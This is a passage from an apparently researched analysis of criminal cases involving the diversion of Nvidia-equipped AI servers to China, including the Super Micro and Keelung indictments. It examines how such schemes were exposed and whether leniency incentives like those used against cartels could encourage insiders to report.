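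His agreement requires him to give prosecutors information and to testify if asked, according to EconoTimes. He began cooperating more than six months after his arrest, but he could still be a very useful witness. As the go-between, he dealt with Liaw, Chang, the brokers and Company-1, so he may know more of the chain than anyone except the two executives. He remains under home detention in New York. The court will sentence him on 8 September 2027, which leaves time for him to testify against Liaw first and for the judge to take that into account.

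EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. But AsiaOne published a Reuters story based on a court filing on 10 October. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) appeared the same day and already described the plea as part of a deal, so Sun pleaded guilty in October. The later date could be when the agreement reached the public docket, or it could be a mistake.

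Judge Edgardo Ramos first set Liaw's trial for 2 November 2026, then in June postponed it to March 2027 (Rubenfeld 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Liaw's lawyer had disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro, and argued that the company's response might contain documents that would help the defence. EconoTimes reported in December that Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027. It doesn't call that date the trial, but since it falls after March, the trial has probably been postponed again.

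Bloomberg's report that Chang had also pleaded not guilty is almost certainly wrong. A defendant normally has to appear before a judge to enter a plea. Prosecutors called Chang a fugitive in March, Constantin wrote in October that he had not appeared in court, and EconoTimes reported that he was living in Taiwan and still at large on 1 December.

### Super Micro's inquiry into itself

Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, told investors in March that the company was a victim, and later said on an earnings call that no one at the company was involved except the people named in the indictment. The independent directors opened an inquiry in April, led by a former Deloitte audit partner and the chair of the board's audit committee, with an outside law firm and forensic accountants. They reviewed the transactions in the indictment and selected sales to other customers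 who had bought restricted products.

The company announced the results on 20 August. The directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew about the alleged scheme or that the company had sold controlled products to banned companies or individuals. The second finding does not rule out sales to front companies, because a supplier could sell to them for years without selling to a banned firm.

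Super Micro also said it had dismissed or otherwise disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policy or its code of conduct. It didn't say how many employees were involved or what they had done. Some may have had nothing to do with Company-1. But if any had suspected the truth and avoided finding out, they would be wilfully blind parties whom the indictment doesn't mention.

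Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, was unimpressed. "They basically said, 'nothing to see here,'" he told Gerut. Gerut pointed out that the announcement left out Liaw's name, the grand jury subpoena and an investigation of Super Micro staff in Taiwan. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, has also subpoenaed documents about the customer in the indictment. The internal inquiry was the second in two years to clear the company's management. The earlier one found no diversion during the period when Liaw was allegedly arranging one, which is a good reason to wait for the trial before relying on the new one, although this time the directors at least knew which customer to examine.

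### The Keelung case

Four days after that announcement, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, indicted nine people over servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) calls this the first known criminal case against an Nvidia employee over chip smuggling. The authorities have published only the defendants' surnames, several of which are the same. The Nvidia manager, Chang, is a different person from the fugitive Chang in the New York case.

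Eight defendants face charges of breach of trust and forgery over the exports. Some reports count nine because they include a defendant charged in a related case about money siphoned from a distributor (Taipei Times, 2026). Breach of trust is a natural charge against an insider because it covers betraying an employer. Taiwan hasn't adopted the US controls on these chips, so its prosecutors, like Singapore's, have built their case on the lies used to obtain the goods.

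#### Getting past the checks

Under the manufacturers' rules, a buyer of B300 servers had to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers, document who would use the servers and for what, and promise not to resell them. For an order of more than eight servers, salespeople and technicians from both Nvidia and Super Micro had to inspect the site, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026).

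The buyer was Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server seller run by two men named Chen. Prosecutors say it got onto the approved list and that by July 2025 the defendants were planning to export the servers. It ordered 130 servers, supposedly for a data centre belonging to Chief Telecom, a company that rents out space for servers. The data centre had too little power and bandwidth for that many, which the defendants allegedly knew and hid.

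An honest inspection would probably have ended the scheme there. Instead, according to the indictment, the Nvidia manager emailed his superiors that the checks were complete and asked them to approve the order (王, 2026, *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*). Nvidia approved it, and Super Micro then agreed to sell. Prosecutors also accuse the manager of concealing that Flying Tiger couldn't afford the servers and that the money came from a Chinese company. They call him the central figure in getting the servers released and are seeking the maximum sentence of five years in prison. Nvidia says it will help Taiwan's authorities resolve the allegations.

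The Singapore chains depended on a data-centre landlord failing to notice or report them. In Keelung, a project manager at Chief Telecom, surnamed Tsai, is among the accused. Chief Telecom said in June that it would tell the authorities if it learned that a customer was breaking the law, but keeping that promise depends on the staff who deal with the customer.

The sale went ahead in three stages. According to prosecutors, 74 of the 130 servers reached buyers in China, and the authorities seized the other 56 in Taiwan before Flying Tiger could export them. Of the 74, 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The Chen in charge of Flying Tiger allegedly made more than $21.2 million from the resale, or about $287,000 a server. He is still at large, and prosecutors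 haven't indicted him. The other Chen, the company's president, is one of the eight people indicted.

#### The colleague who found out

The case involved two Super Micro sales managers, Lin and Wang. Lin was handling the order. While the second batch was being delivered, Wang allegedly hinted to Lin that he knew the servers were going to China. Lin agreed to give Wang a share of the profits. According to prosecutors, 王 reports, Lin was afraid the scheme would be exposed.

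If that account is right, Wang was briefly the greatest threat to the scheme. He knew the destination, worked for the deceived supplier and could have gone to its compliance team as a witness rather than a suspect. His discovery raised the organisers' costs, which they could afford with $287,000 coming in for each server. It also added another participant who knew the destination and now had as much reason as the others to stay quiet.

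In this part of the indictment, everyone who heard about the scheme found a way to earn money from it. Wang, too, told a trader about the servers. The trader, who was also called Wang and headed a company named Long Wins, then contacted Lu, the chief executive of the distributor Albatron, with details of another possible buyer in China.

#### How it came to light

Investigators seem to have found the scheme by accident. 三立新聞網's *盜賣晶片藏鏡人／輝達美超微台灣高層涉盜賣 中國3藏鏡人身分曝光* (2026) reports that the Keelung prosecutors were investigating drug smuggling when they came across the servers. 商傳媒, another Taiwanese outlet, credits customs officers, who noticed something odd about the last 56 servers and stopped them. Super Micro said its own cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees.

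These accounts could all be true, each of a different stage of the case. Lin, Yang and Chung report in *Tech execs held in China chip smuggling case* that investigators searched homes, warehouses and workplaces on 20 May 2026 and found 50 servers and NT$9 million in cash. They detained Chen, the trader Wang and a customs agent surnamed Yu. On 29 June they searched the offices of Super Micro, Albatron and Chief Telecom, and the court then ordered the detention of Lu and the two Super Micro managers. TechNews reported that the coast guard's Keelung unit took part in those searches, which is consistent with the case having grown out of an ordinary smuggling inquiry. Investigators acted against the Nvidia manager on 24 July. Super Micro could have helped to identify its own employees in June, but by then investigators had already had the servers for more than a month.

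No published account credits a participant with starting the case, and all of them describe detection from outside. The version involving the drug inquiry is especially discouraging for anyone who hopes compliance rules will catch diversions, because that inquiry had nothing to do with chips.

#### Who confessed

Two defendants, Lu of Albatron and Lin's friend Ho, who heads an electronics company, admitted all of their offences and assisted the investigation, and prosecutors asked the court to be lenient with them. Both are accused, with Lin, of using false invoices to take about NT$39 million from Albatron. Ho, the ninth defendant, is charged only over that money. Lu is also one of the eight charged over the exports, so he may be the only person in that group to have confessed, although 王's report mentions his confession in connection with the invoices and gives no details of what he said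 about China.

Lu's cooperation, like Sun's, came after his arrest, but he was in a good position to defect earlier. He had allegedly introduced Flying Tiger to a Chinese buyer when the original customer couldn't pay, so he knew about the diversion when only two of the 130 servers had been delivered. If he had gone to Nvidia's or Super Micro's headquarters then, they could have stopped delivery of the other 128.

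None of the reports up to 1 December 2026 mentions a verdict for any of the nine.

### Counting the parties

The table uses the Tampa conventions for both cases. It leaves out Ho, who allegedly helped hide money, and the people who made and staged dummy servers in the New York case, because the real servers were already gone by then. It lists Nvidia as a deceived party in the Keelung column because the sale needed Nvidia's approval.

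| Role | New York case, fewest possible | Keelung case, fewest possible | What they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders at the server maker | 2 (Liaw, Chang) | 2 (Lin, Wang) | Knowing, as charged |
| Insider at the chip designer | None alleged | 1 (Chang) | Knowing, as charged |
| Officers of the declared buyer | 2 | 2 (the two Chens) | Knowing, according to prosecutors |
| Brokers and traders | 3 (Sun, Broker-1 and another) | 1 (Wang of Long Wins) | Knowing; Sun has pleaded guilty |
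| Distributor | None alleged | 1 (Lu) | Knowing, as charged |
| Data centre employee | None alleged | 1 (Tsai) | Knew the site was unsuitable, as charged |
| Repacking firm or customs agent | 1 | 1 (Yu) | Repacking firm unclear; Yu knowing, as charged |
| Manufacturers | 1 (Super Micro) | 2 (Super Micro, Nvidia) | Deceived |
| Recipient in Indonesia | None alleged | 1 | Unclear |
| Buyers in China | 2 | 2 | Knew the destination |
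| Banks | 2 | 2 | Probably deceived |
| Other carriers, one for each leg | 2 | 6 | Probably deceived |
| Total | 15 | 22 | |

The lower figures count the people charged, three in New York and eight in Keelung. Among the parties counted in the upper figures, nine in the New York case knew where the servers were going, if the allegations are true, and as many as eleven did in the Keelung case.

The Keelung scheme was far smaller. At the American factory price of about $550,000 each, its 130 servers were worth around $72 million, or roughly 3 percent of Company-1's purchases, and only 74 got through. The number of people charged differs partly because of prosecutors' choices, since the Keelung indictment charges people down to a customs agent, while the New York one doesn't name Company-1's executives. The extra legs of the route account for four of the additional parties.

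The rules for B300 servers probably explain some of the rest. The scheme needed a data centre that could pass as the destination and someone at Nvidia to vouch for an inspection, and it allegedly recruited one person at a data centre and one at Nvidia. Hsu's network in Houston grew similarly after agents seized its goods in Atlanta. In the New York case, one co-founder apparently had enough authority to do the work of several lower-ranking helpers. He and Chang allegedly helped write the documents that let Company-1 pass as a customer for about two years, and when colleagues objected, he was senior enough to press for the shipments to resume.

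## Defection and the other ways schemes come to light

At least nine people allegedly knew where Company-1's servers were going, and no published account describes any of them reporting it. People in smuggling schemes do sometimes talk to agents after an arrest, to a journalist, or to a colleague who then asks for a share, but most of what they say comes too late to expose the scheme or reveals too little.

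### What counts as defection

*Defection* is when a participant chooses to report the scheme before investigators arrest or question him. He must have done something the diversion needed while knowing that the goods were going to a forbidden destination. He must also have told somebody who could act, such as BIS, the police, the deceived supplier or a newspaper, enough to identify the scheme. His motive doesn't matter, so a broker who informs on partners because they cheated him has defected just as much as one who informs out of guilt.

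Proving a defection requires knowing who made the report, when they made it, and what they knew at the time. Court testimony can establish all three, but a press release thanking "partners" doesn't establish any of them.

Schemes can also come to light in these ways:

- *Detection* is discovery by someone outside the scheme, such as a customs officer or an auditor. A dated inspection record is good evidence of it, provided that no tip prompted the inspection.
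- In a *report by a deceived party*, a firm or employee whom the smugglers lied to notices something and tells the authorities. The best evidence is a dated message that the agency confirms receiving. A company's later claim to have helped is weaker, since any company would like the credit.
- An *anonymous tip* could come from a defector, a deceived employee, a competitor or a neighbour. It stays in a class of its own until somebody identifies the sender.
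- *Cooperation after arrest* is information from a participant who has already been caught, like Sun's in the New York case. Court papers usually settle the matter, because they date both the arrest and the agreement.

A single case can involve several of these at different stages.

### The thwarted Thailand scheme

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Georgia charged three men with conspiring to send AI servers to China through Thailand. Tommy Shad English ran an IT equipment distributor in Georgia, and Matthew Kelly ran a consulting and systems business in New York. Stanley Yi Zheng, whose warning to Kelly about mentioning China was described earlier, had a Hong Kong company that supposedly sold fitness electronics. None of them had been convicted as of the announcement, and what follows is allegation. The two orders they are known to have placed both failed.

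The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* dates the start of the conspiracy to May 2023. That October, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California manufacturer, supposedly for a company in Thailand. Of these, 600 contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China, and English signed a certificate stating that they weren't going there. In January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

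Prosecutors don't name the manufacturer, but CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* says it was probably Super Micro, based on the model number on a purchase order. The order, dated 29 December 2023, was for 232 servers at a total of $61.8 million, and may have been a first instalment of the larger deal.

#### Who noticed, and whom they told

Super Micro's staff noticed a problem first, when English asked them to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread about a coming compliance review. On 26 January somebody at the company replied that Zheng's firm was based in China and that it was "odd" nobody from the Thai buyer was on the thread. The company also reminded English that it couldn't sell to businesses with headquarters in China.

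The chip designer then carried out its own review. Prosecutors don't name it either, but Nvidia has commented on the case as the company concerned. In early February, its staff tried and failed to verify the Thai end user. According to CRN, their suspicions led Super Micro to put the order on hold and refund English's money.

In the published accounts, Nvidia's staff told Super Micro, and Super Micro told English. Neither company is reported to have told BIS. Telling the customer may have been a natural way to ask for an explanation, but it also showed him what to fix. In April 2024 he came back to Super Micro on behalf of a second Thai company, with another signed end-user statement. He wanted 500 servers, according to the Justice Department, or 500 H100 GPUs, according to CRN. That deal also failed, and prosecutors haven't said why.

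#### The email to BIS

BIS learned about English early in 2024 from an anonymous email accusing his company of taking part, or trying to take part, in transshipping controlled goods to China. The sender attached screenshots of emails in which English, Zheng and others were setting up the deal.

Whoever sent the screenshots had access to the emails, which limits who it could have been. The sender might have been one of English's own employees, a middleman who had fallen out with him, or a worried salesperson at Super Micro. Other people had also heard about the Chinese customers. In March 2024 Kelly drafted a message inviting new partners to act as a "pass through" for buyers in China, and when Zheng objected, Kelly replied that he had told others similar things.

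If the sender was helping with the deal and knew about China, this was the clearest defection in any of the chip cases. If the sender worked in Super Micro's sales office and had only just understood what English was doing, the report came from inside a company that had been deceived. The sender's access to the emails doesn't show which is true, since either kind of person could have taken the screenshots.

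Tom's Hardware guessed in *Three individuals charged with attempting to break US sanctions on AI chips* that the manufacturer had probably reported the men. CRN obtained the charging document, which refers to an anonymous email instead. Both accounts could be right if a Super Micro employee sent the email, but a company making an official report has little reason to hide its name.

The email was not enough to finish the case. Two years later, on 13 February 2026, border officers stopped Kelly at Newark airport after a flight from Rome and took his laptop and phone. The phone contained a group chat called "GPU Partnership", in which Zheng had discussed the chips' prices in China and English had said he had faked some material. Prosecutors filed charges five weeks later. Agents may have spent the two years gathering other evidence, but most of the messages prosecutors have quoted came from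 the group chat.

English had also written in the chat that he wanted written assurance that nothing illegal was going on. He compared the servers to gold and said he couldn't risk losing his partnership with the manufacturer. With that worry, he might have reported the others if someone had given him a good enough reason. He might also have wanted the assurance so he could show it to investigators later.

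#### Nvidia's claim to the credit

After the charges, an Nvidia spokesperson told CRN that the case showed "our due diligence process works well". This is a fair description of the first order, which failed at least partly because Nvidia's staff couldn't find a real user in Thailand.

Nvidia later went further, telling Bloomberg that its diligence efforts "have led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers". That would be true of this case only if Nvidia had passed its suspicions to the government, directly or through Super Micro. It may have done so in a report that prosecutors did not mention. The public evidence indicates that Nvidia's checks stopped a sale, but that an email from an unknown person started the investigation.

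### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

The best-known report by a deceived supplier came from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and did not involve servers. TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs, including Nvidia's. Since 2020, American rules have barred it from making advanced chips for Huawei, a Chinese technology company that designs the Ascend line of AI processors.

In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to see who made them, opened Huawei's Ascend 910B processor and found a chip made by TSMC. Reuters reported in October that TechInsights had told TSMC before publishing anything, and that TSMC had then informed the US Commerce Department. TSMC also stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied having any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

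The Financial Times reported, somewhat differently, that TSMC contacted the US government after a customer ordered a chip that resembled the 910B. If so, TSMC's own staff noticed the resemblance and deserve more credit. The two accounts are compatible, since the teardown could have prompted TSMC to review its past orders.

TSMC could trace the silicon to Sophgo because a chip design normally belongs to a single customer, and TSMC could compare the chip's layout with the files Sophgo had sent. A diverted Nvidia server, by contrast, looks the same as thousands of lawful ones, so an investigator needs its serial number to find out who bought it.

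The discovery came late. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS, citing government officials, wrote in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these chips and that Huawei had them. If Sophgo was a front, some of its engineers presumably realised that it was ordering a processor they hadn't designed, but none is publicly known to have said so.

BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Three months later, Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more. TSMC's report may therefore also have been a *voluntary self-disclosure*, a firm's report of its own violation. That would not make it a defection, because no one has shown that TSMC knew who the chips were for. Neither report involved a criminal charge against TSMC or Sophgo.

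### What insiders told short sellers and journalists

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. Because it profits from bad news about a company, it has reason to look for people who will share that news. Hindenburg Research's *Super Micro*, published in August 2024, disclosed that the firm had bet against the company's shares. The report drew on three months of interviews with former employees and others, along with lawsuits and customs records.

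Much of Hindenburg's report concerned accounting, but it also alleged export violations. Hindenburg examined more than 45,000 trade records and concluded that shipments of Super Micro components to Russia had roughly tripled after the invasion of Ukraine, apparently in breach of American bans. Some went through newly formed shell companies in Turkey and Hong Kong. At least 46 companies that handled the goods were under sanctions or on US government watchlists. Hindenburg also criticised about $196 million in sales to a Chinese joint venture part-owned by Fiberhome, a state-run company that the US had blacklisted in 2020. Super Micro defended the sales by saying that the venture itself was not on the list.

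Former employees spoke at length about Wally Liaw, who had resigned in January 2018 during an accounting scandal, returned as a consultant in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023. One former executive told Hindenburg they had questioned the decision to bring him back. Liaw has pleaded not guilty in New York, but if the indictment is right, the diversion through Company-1 was under way when Hindenburg published these doubts. Hindenburg's summary of findings doesn't mention AI servers going to China through Southeast Asia, even though Company-1 was by then buying nearly $100 million worth of servers a quarter.

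Some of these sources had taken part in what they criticised. One former salesperson described pushing products to distributors based on invented demand forecasts. That comes close to a confession, but it was about revenue, not exports. Hindenburg's case on Russia rests mainly on trade records, so it counts as detection by an outsider. In April 2024, a former manager sued Super Micro, alleging among other things that it had rehired people linked to the old accounting violations.

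Some people involved in smuggling have talked to journalists. The student who carried six chips home from Singapore told the Wall Street Journal about it, and the brokers in Shenzhen described their trade to 财经杂志 in some detail. They knew what they were doing, and nobody had arrested them. They still don't count as defectors, because they explained how the trade works but, as far as is publicly known, didn't give anyone enough information to stop a particular scheme.

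Bloomberg's sources told it that Company-1 was OBON after prosecutors had unsealed the indictment, so they named a suspect in a scheme that the government had already exposed. The sources could as easily have been officials as participants.

### Nvidia as a possible reporter

Nvidia can see more of the market than any server maker. A buyer whom Super Micro turns away may try Dell, and both companies need Nvidia's chips to fill the order. Nvidia could notice that the same front company was behind both requests. If the buyer had deceived Nvidia, the company could report the buyer to BIS without admitting any wrongdoing of its own.

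Nvidia's checks worked in the Thailand case, where its staff went looking for the end user, but failed in Keelung, where its own manager allegedly vouched for an inspection. According to Bloomberg, two official Nvidia partners based in Singapore have come under government scrutiny over suspected trade violations. The Chinese parent of a third has told Beijing that it bought Super Micro servers with banned Nvidia chips. The parent had no obvious reason to hide this from its own government, and Nvidia could have learned of it by reading the parent's disclosure.

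*NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) relayed reports in October that US officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed only after Commerce investigators had asked for the sales records.

#### The plan of 30 November

Nvidia announced new measures the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress. Cloud companies outside the United States will have to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software to show where their GPUs are, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. This requirement could help a great deal if the software is hard to fool. A dummy server could not report anything, and a cluster that stopped reporting would give Nvidia a reason to ask questions. The requirement would do less to expose a front company that doesn't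 pose as a cloud provider.

Nvidia will also appoint a compliance chief, who will report to CEO Jensen Huang and the board. Reuters' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026) notes that an earlier plan had routed the job through a committee. Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, so under the new plan a compliance chief who suspected a customer like Megaspeed would report to someone with a personal connection to it. The compliance chief could also take those suspicions to the board, if willing to bypass him.

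#### The testimony

On 1 December Jensen Huang spent about twelve hours under oath with two House committees. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that, by the committees' count, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made on the company or why it had stopped the sales.

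Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs that committee, said that if these answers were truthful, they showed "willful blindness" (Curi 2026, *Willful blindness*). A willfully blind person must have suspected the truth, so ignorance alone isn't enough, and the head of a company as large as Nvidia may not know one customer's order history. It is more surprising that he couldn't recall why the sales had stopped, since Commerce was investigating Megaspeed at the time.

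Huang's written statement was firmer. He said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, and that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to customers it thought were diverting them. He had once been certain that there wasn't any smuggling, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China* (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, said Huang now acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China.

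The headline *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026) overstates the testimony quoted in the article. In that testimony, Huang said only that he had seen reports of smuggling, and he did not deny them. Acknowledging that smugglers have moved Nvidia's chips is not an admission that Nvidia knowingly sold the chips to them.

Nvidia's chief lawyer, general counsel Tim Teter, may have given the more useful evidence the next day. He would normally have a say in whether the company reported a suspicion to the government. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that Teter had questions about Huang's motives over Megaspeed and believed Huang had withheld information from him. The committee's Republican side chose these points, so the summary may leave out answers that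 helped Nvidia. If Teter is right, knowledge was split between Nvidia's chief executive and the lawyer who needed the facts, the same problem that hampered Singapore's police.

More may come out. The committees released the full transcript of Huang's interview on 4 December. At a hearing the day before, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). So far, no public record shows that Nvidia prompted an investigation by reporting a diversion.

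### What first exposed each case

The table covers the AI chip cases described so far. It leaves out Hindenburg's allegations about Russia, the Florida biochemicals and the Eleview shipments, which concerned other goods. "Not public" means no one has said what first brought the scheme to the authorities' attention.

| Case | What first exposed it | Class | Latest known legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
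| Student courier | His own account to a newspaper | Press interview | Reported by the press |
| Tampa | Not public | Not public | Four people charged |
| ALX Solutions | Not public | Not public | Two people charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Not public; BIS had stopped one shipment before it received information about the New Jersey pallets | Not public | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
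| Earthmade Computer | Not public | Not public | One person charged |
| Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life | Message to the Singapore authorities | Anonymous tip | Five people and six companies charged |
| Megaspeed | Commerce Department monitoring | Detection | No charges; on the Entity List |
| Super Micro and Company-1 | Not public; Super Micro's audits came before the BIS hold | Not public | Three people charged, of whom Sun pleaded guilty and Liaw not guilty |
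| Keelung | A drug inquiry or a customs check | Detection | Nine people indicted |
| Thwarted Thailand scheme | Email to BIS with screenshots | Anonymous tip | Three people charged |
| TSMC and Sophgo | TechInsights' teardown, by most accounts | Detection, then a report by a deceived party | No known charges; Sophgo on the Entity List |

None of the 11 cases is proven to have started with a defector. Five have no public explanation and two began with anonymous tips, so defectors could have started anywhere from zero to seven of them. The public evidence can't narrow that range much further.

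Secrecy about informants is the main reason. American courts generally let the government withhold an informant's name unless the defence has a real need for it. A criminal complaint also needs only enough facts to show probable cause. In the Justice Department's complaint against Yuan, the BIS agent Tyler Fox wrote that he had not set out everything he knew. A participant could have called BIS about any of the five unexplained cases without the published papers mentioning it.

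Even when authorities appear to have detected smuggling themselves, they may have started from a tip. Reuters reported in 2013 that American drug agents were trained to hide the source of a lead by building a second trail of evidence, a practice known as parallel construction. A customs officer who reports finding a suspicious container may have been told which one to open. Nothing suggests that this happened in Keelung or with Megaspeed, but outsiders would have trouble telling if it had.

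Some defections would never appear in the table. If a forwarder's clerk warned a supplier and the supplier cancelled the order, there might be no prosecution and no news story. The table also contains few trials, where an informant is most likely to have to testify. A guilty plea can end a case before anyone has to explain what prompted the investigation.

Still, the silence is some evidence, though weak, that defections are uncommon. Authorities can mention a tip without identifying the sender, as they did in Singapore and in the Thailand case. They also have a reason to mention tips, since smugglers who believe their partners are informing on them will find it harder to work together. Yet prosecutors didn't say that a participant came forward in Tampa or Los Angeles. If Liaw's case goes to trial in 2027, it may reveal why BIS asked for the hold on Company-1's shipments.

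## What a participant gains or loses by reporting

Competition authorities have been dealing with silent accomplices for much longer than BIS has. Like the knowing parties to a diversion, the members of a price-fixing cartel know about the crime, profit from it and expect punishment if anyone talks. Since the 1990s, the authorities have persuaded many cartel members to talk by offering leniency to whoever reports first.

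### How antitrust leniency works

The US Justice Department's Antitrust Division gives immunity from prosecution to the first cartel member that reports, if it stops colluding, cooperates and compensates its victims. The second can usually hope only for a reduced penalty. A company's lawyer can reserve first place by telephone while the company gathers its evidence, so a few hours can decide which member gets immunity.

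The Division had offered leniency since 1978, but officials could refuse it at their discretion, and companies applied only about once a year. In 1993 it made immunity automatic for the first company to report before an investigation began, and possible for one that reported later. It also extended the automatic immunity to directors and employees who confessed with the company. By the Division's count, applications rose to about one a month, and later to about two.

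Rhône-Poulenc reported the vitamin cartel, which American prosecutors broke up in 1999, and paid no criminal fine. Hoffmann-La Roche paid $500 million and BASF $225 million. An executive who knows of such a case has to worry that his counterparts at the other firms might report, even if he trusts them not to cheat on prices.

The Justice Department replaced most of its policies on corporate crime in March 2026 but left this one unchanged, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*. No equivalent policy exists for export crimes.

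### The evidence from cartels

A rise in applications is weak evidence that leniency works. The cartels that members report may have been about to collapse anyway, and nobody can count the ones that stay hidden.

In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Nathan Miller addressed this problem by predicting how the number of discovered cartels should change if leniency works. Discoveries should jump when the policy starts, because members of existing cartels confess, and then fall below their old level, because fewer firms risk forming new ones. He found this pattern in twenty years of American indictments around the 1993 reform. Using a model, he estimated that leniency cut the rate of cartel formation by 59 percent and raised the detection rate by 62 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, since he couldn't observe cartels forming, and they come from one reform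 in one country.

European evidence is less encouraging. Steffen Brenner's *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (2009) examined 61 cartels that the European Commission dealt with between 1990 and 2003. After the Commission introduced leniency in 1996, its investigations were about a year and a half shorter, but Brenner found no clear sign that cartels had become less stable. This may be because the 1996 programme gave applicants less certainty of immunity than the American one.

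In a laboratory, experimenters can see every cartel, including those that nobody reports. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni and colleagues (2012) had pairs of participants, who could collude at the risk of a fine, set prices repeatedly. Leniency for those who reported reduced the number of cartels, but the surviving cartels kept prices high. When the experimenters paid informants out of the other player's fine, prices fell to the competitive level. The students played for small sums and didn't face prison or angry business partners, so the ranking of the policies is more informative than the size of the effects.

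### The choice as a formula

A participant in a diversion who is deciding whether to report can compare two sums:

- Staying in is worth G − [q + (1 − q)h]S.
- Reporting is worth R − L − c.

G is what the participant gains by keeping quiet, and S is the penalty if he is caught, with prison counted as the amount he would pay to avoid it. Outsiders detect the scheme with probability q. If they don't, which happens with probability 1 − q, another participant reports it first with probability h. The expression in square brackets is therefore his total chance of punishment. R is the reward for reporting, L is the reduced penalty he still faces if he reports, and c is what he loses from retaliation and lost trade.

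Suppose a hypothetical participant faces G = 3, S = 20, R = 0, L = 1 and c = 1, in millions of dollars, with q = 0.1. If he is sure that nobody else will report, h is 0. Staying in is then worth 3 − 0.1 × 20 = +1 and reporting is worth 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, so he stays. If he instead thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a partner will report, his total chance of punishment rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, and staying in is worth 3 − 0.37 × 20 = −4.4. Reporting is still worth −2, so he reports.

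Reporting and staying in are worth the same when h = [(G + L + c − R)/S − q]/(1 − q), which here is one in six. If leniency were weaker and reporting cut his penalty only by half, to L = 10, he would have to think a partner was about 67 percent likely to report before reporting became the better choice. With a reward of R = 5 and L back at 1, reporting is worth +3, more than staying in even if he trusts his partners completely.

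A participant can switch from staying quiet to reporting just because he becomes more suspicious of his partners, even if policing and penalties stay the same. His partners are also guessing whether he will report them. A group whose members trust each other can therefore stay quiet under the same terms that would make members of a less trusting group rush to confess.

The formula assumes that he reports first. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a partner has already reported, and latecomers pay the full penalty, his expected L rises from 1 to 2.9 and reporting is worth −3.9. This is still slightly better than −4.4, but the chance that a partner has already reported grows the longer he waits.

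### What American law offers a firm

A firm that thinks it has broken the export rules can make a voluntary self-disclosure to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's enforcement rules, *Part 764*, treat this as a mitigating factor and a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation as an aggravating one. The firm notifies BIS first and then normally has 180 days to send a full account.

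Participants have a reason to report first, because a disclosure counts only if it arrives before the government has learned much the same thing from someone else and opened an inquiry. But reporting first brings much less benefit than it does in antitrust. BIS decides how much weight to give the disclosure and can still refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution.

A firm's disclosure also counts only if senior management authorised it. This makes sense if the rule is meant to reward companies, but it doesn't help a junior employee who sees that the boss is smuggling.

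Under the regulations, firms that discover somebody else's violation "may" notify BIS but don't have to, although anyone who has made a statement to the government must correct it on learning that a material fact has changed. BIS has tried to encourage such reports. Shearman and Sterling's *Commerce Raises Enforcement and Compliance Profile* (2023) describes a memorandum covering disclosures about others as well as self-disclosures. Under it, a firm whose tip leads to enforcement can earn credit towards a future case against itself. This credit is useful to Nvidia or Super Micro, which sell so much that they may well need it one day, but of little use to a shell company that expects to exist for six months.

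#### How much a disclosure saves

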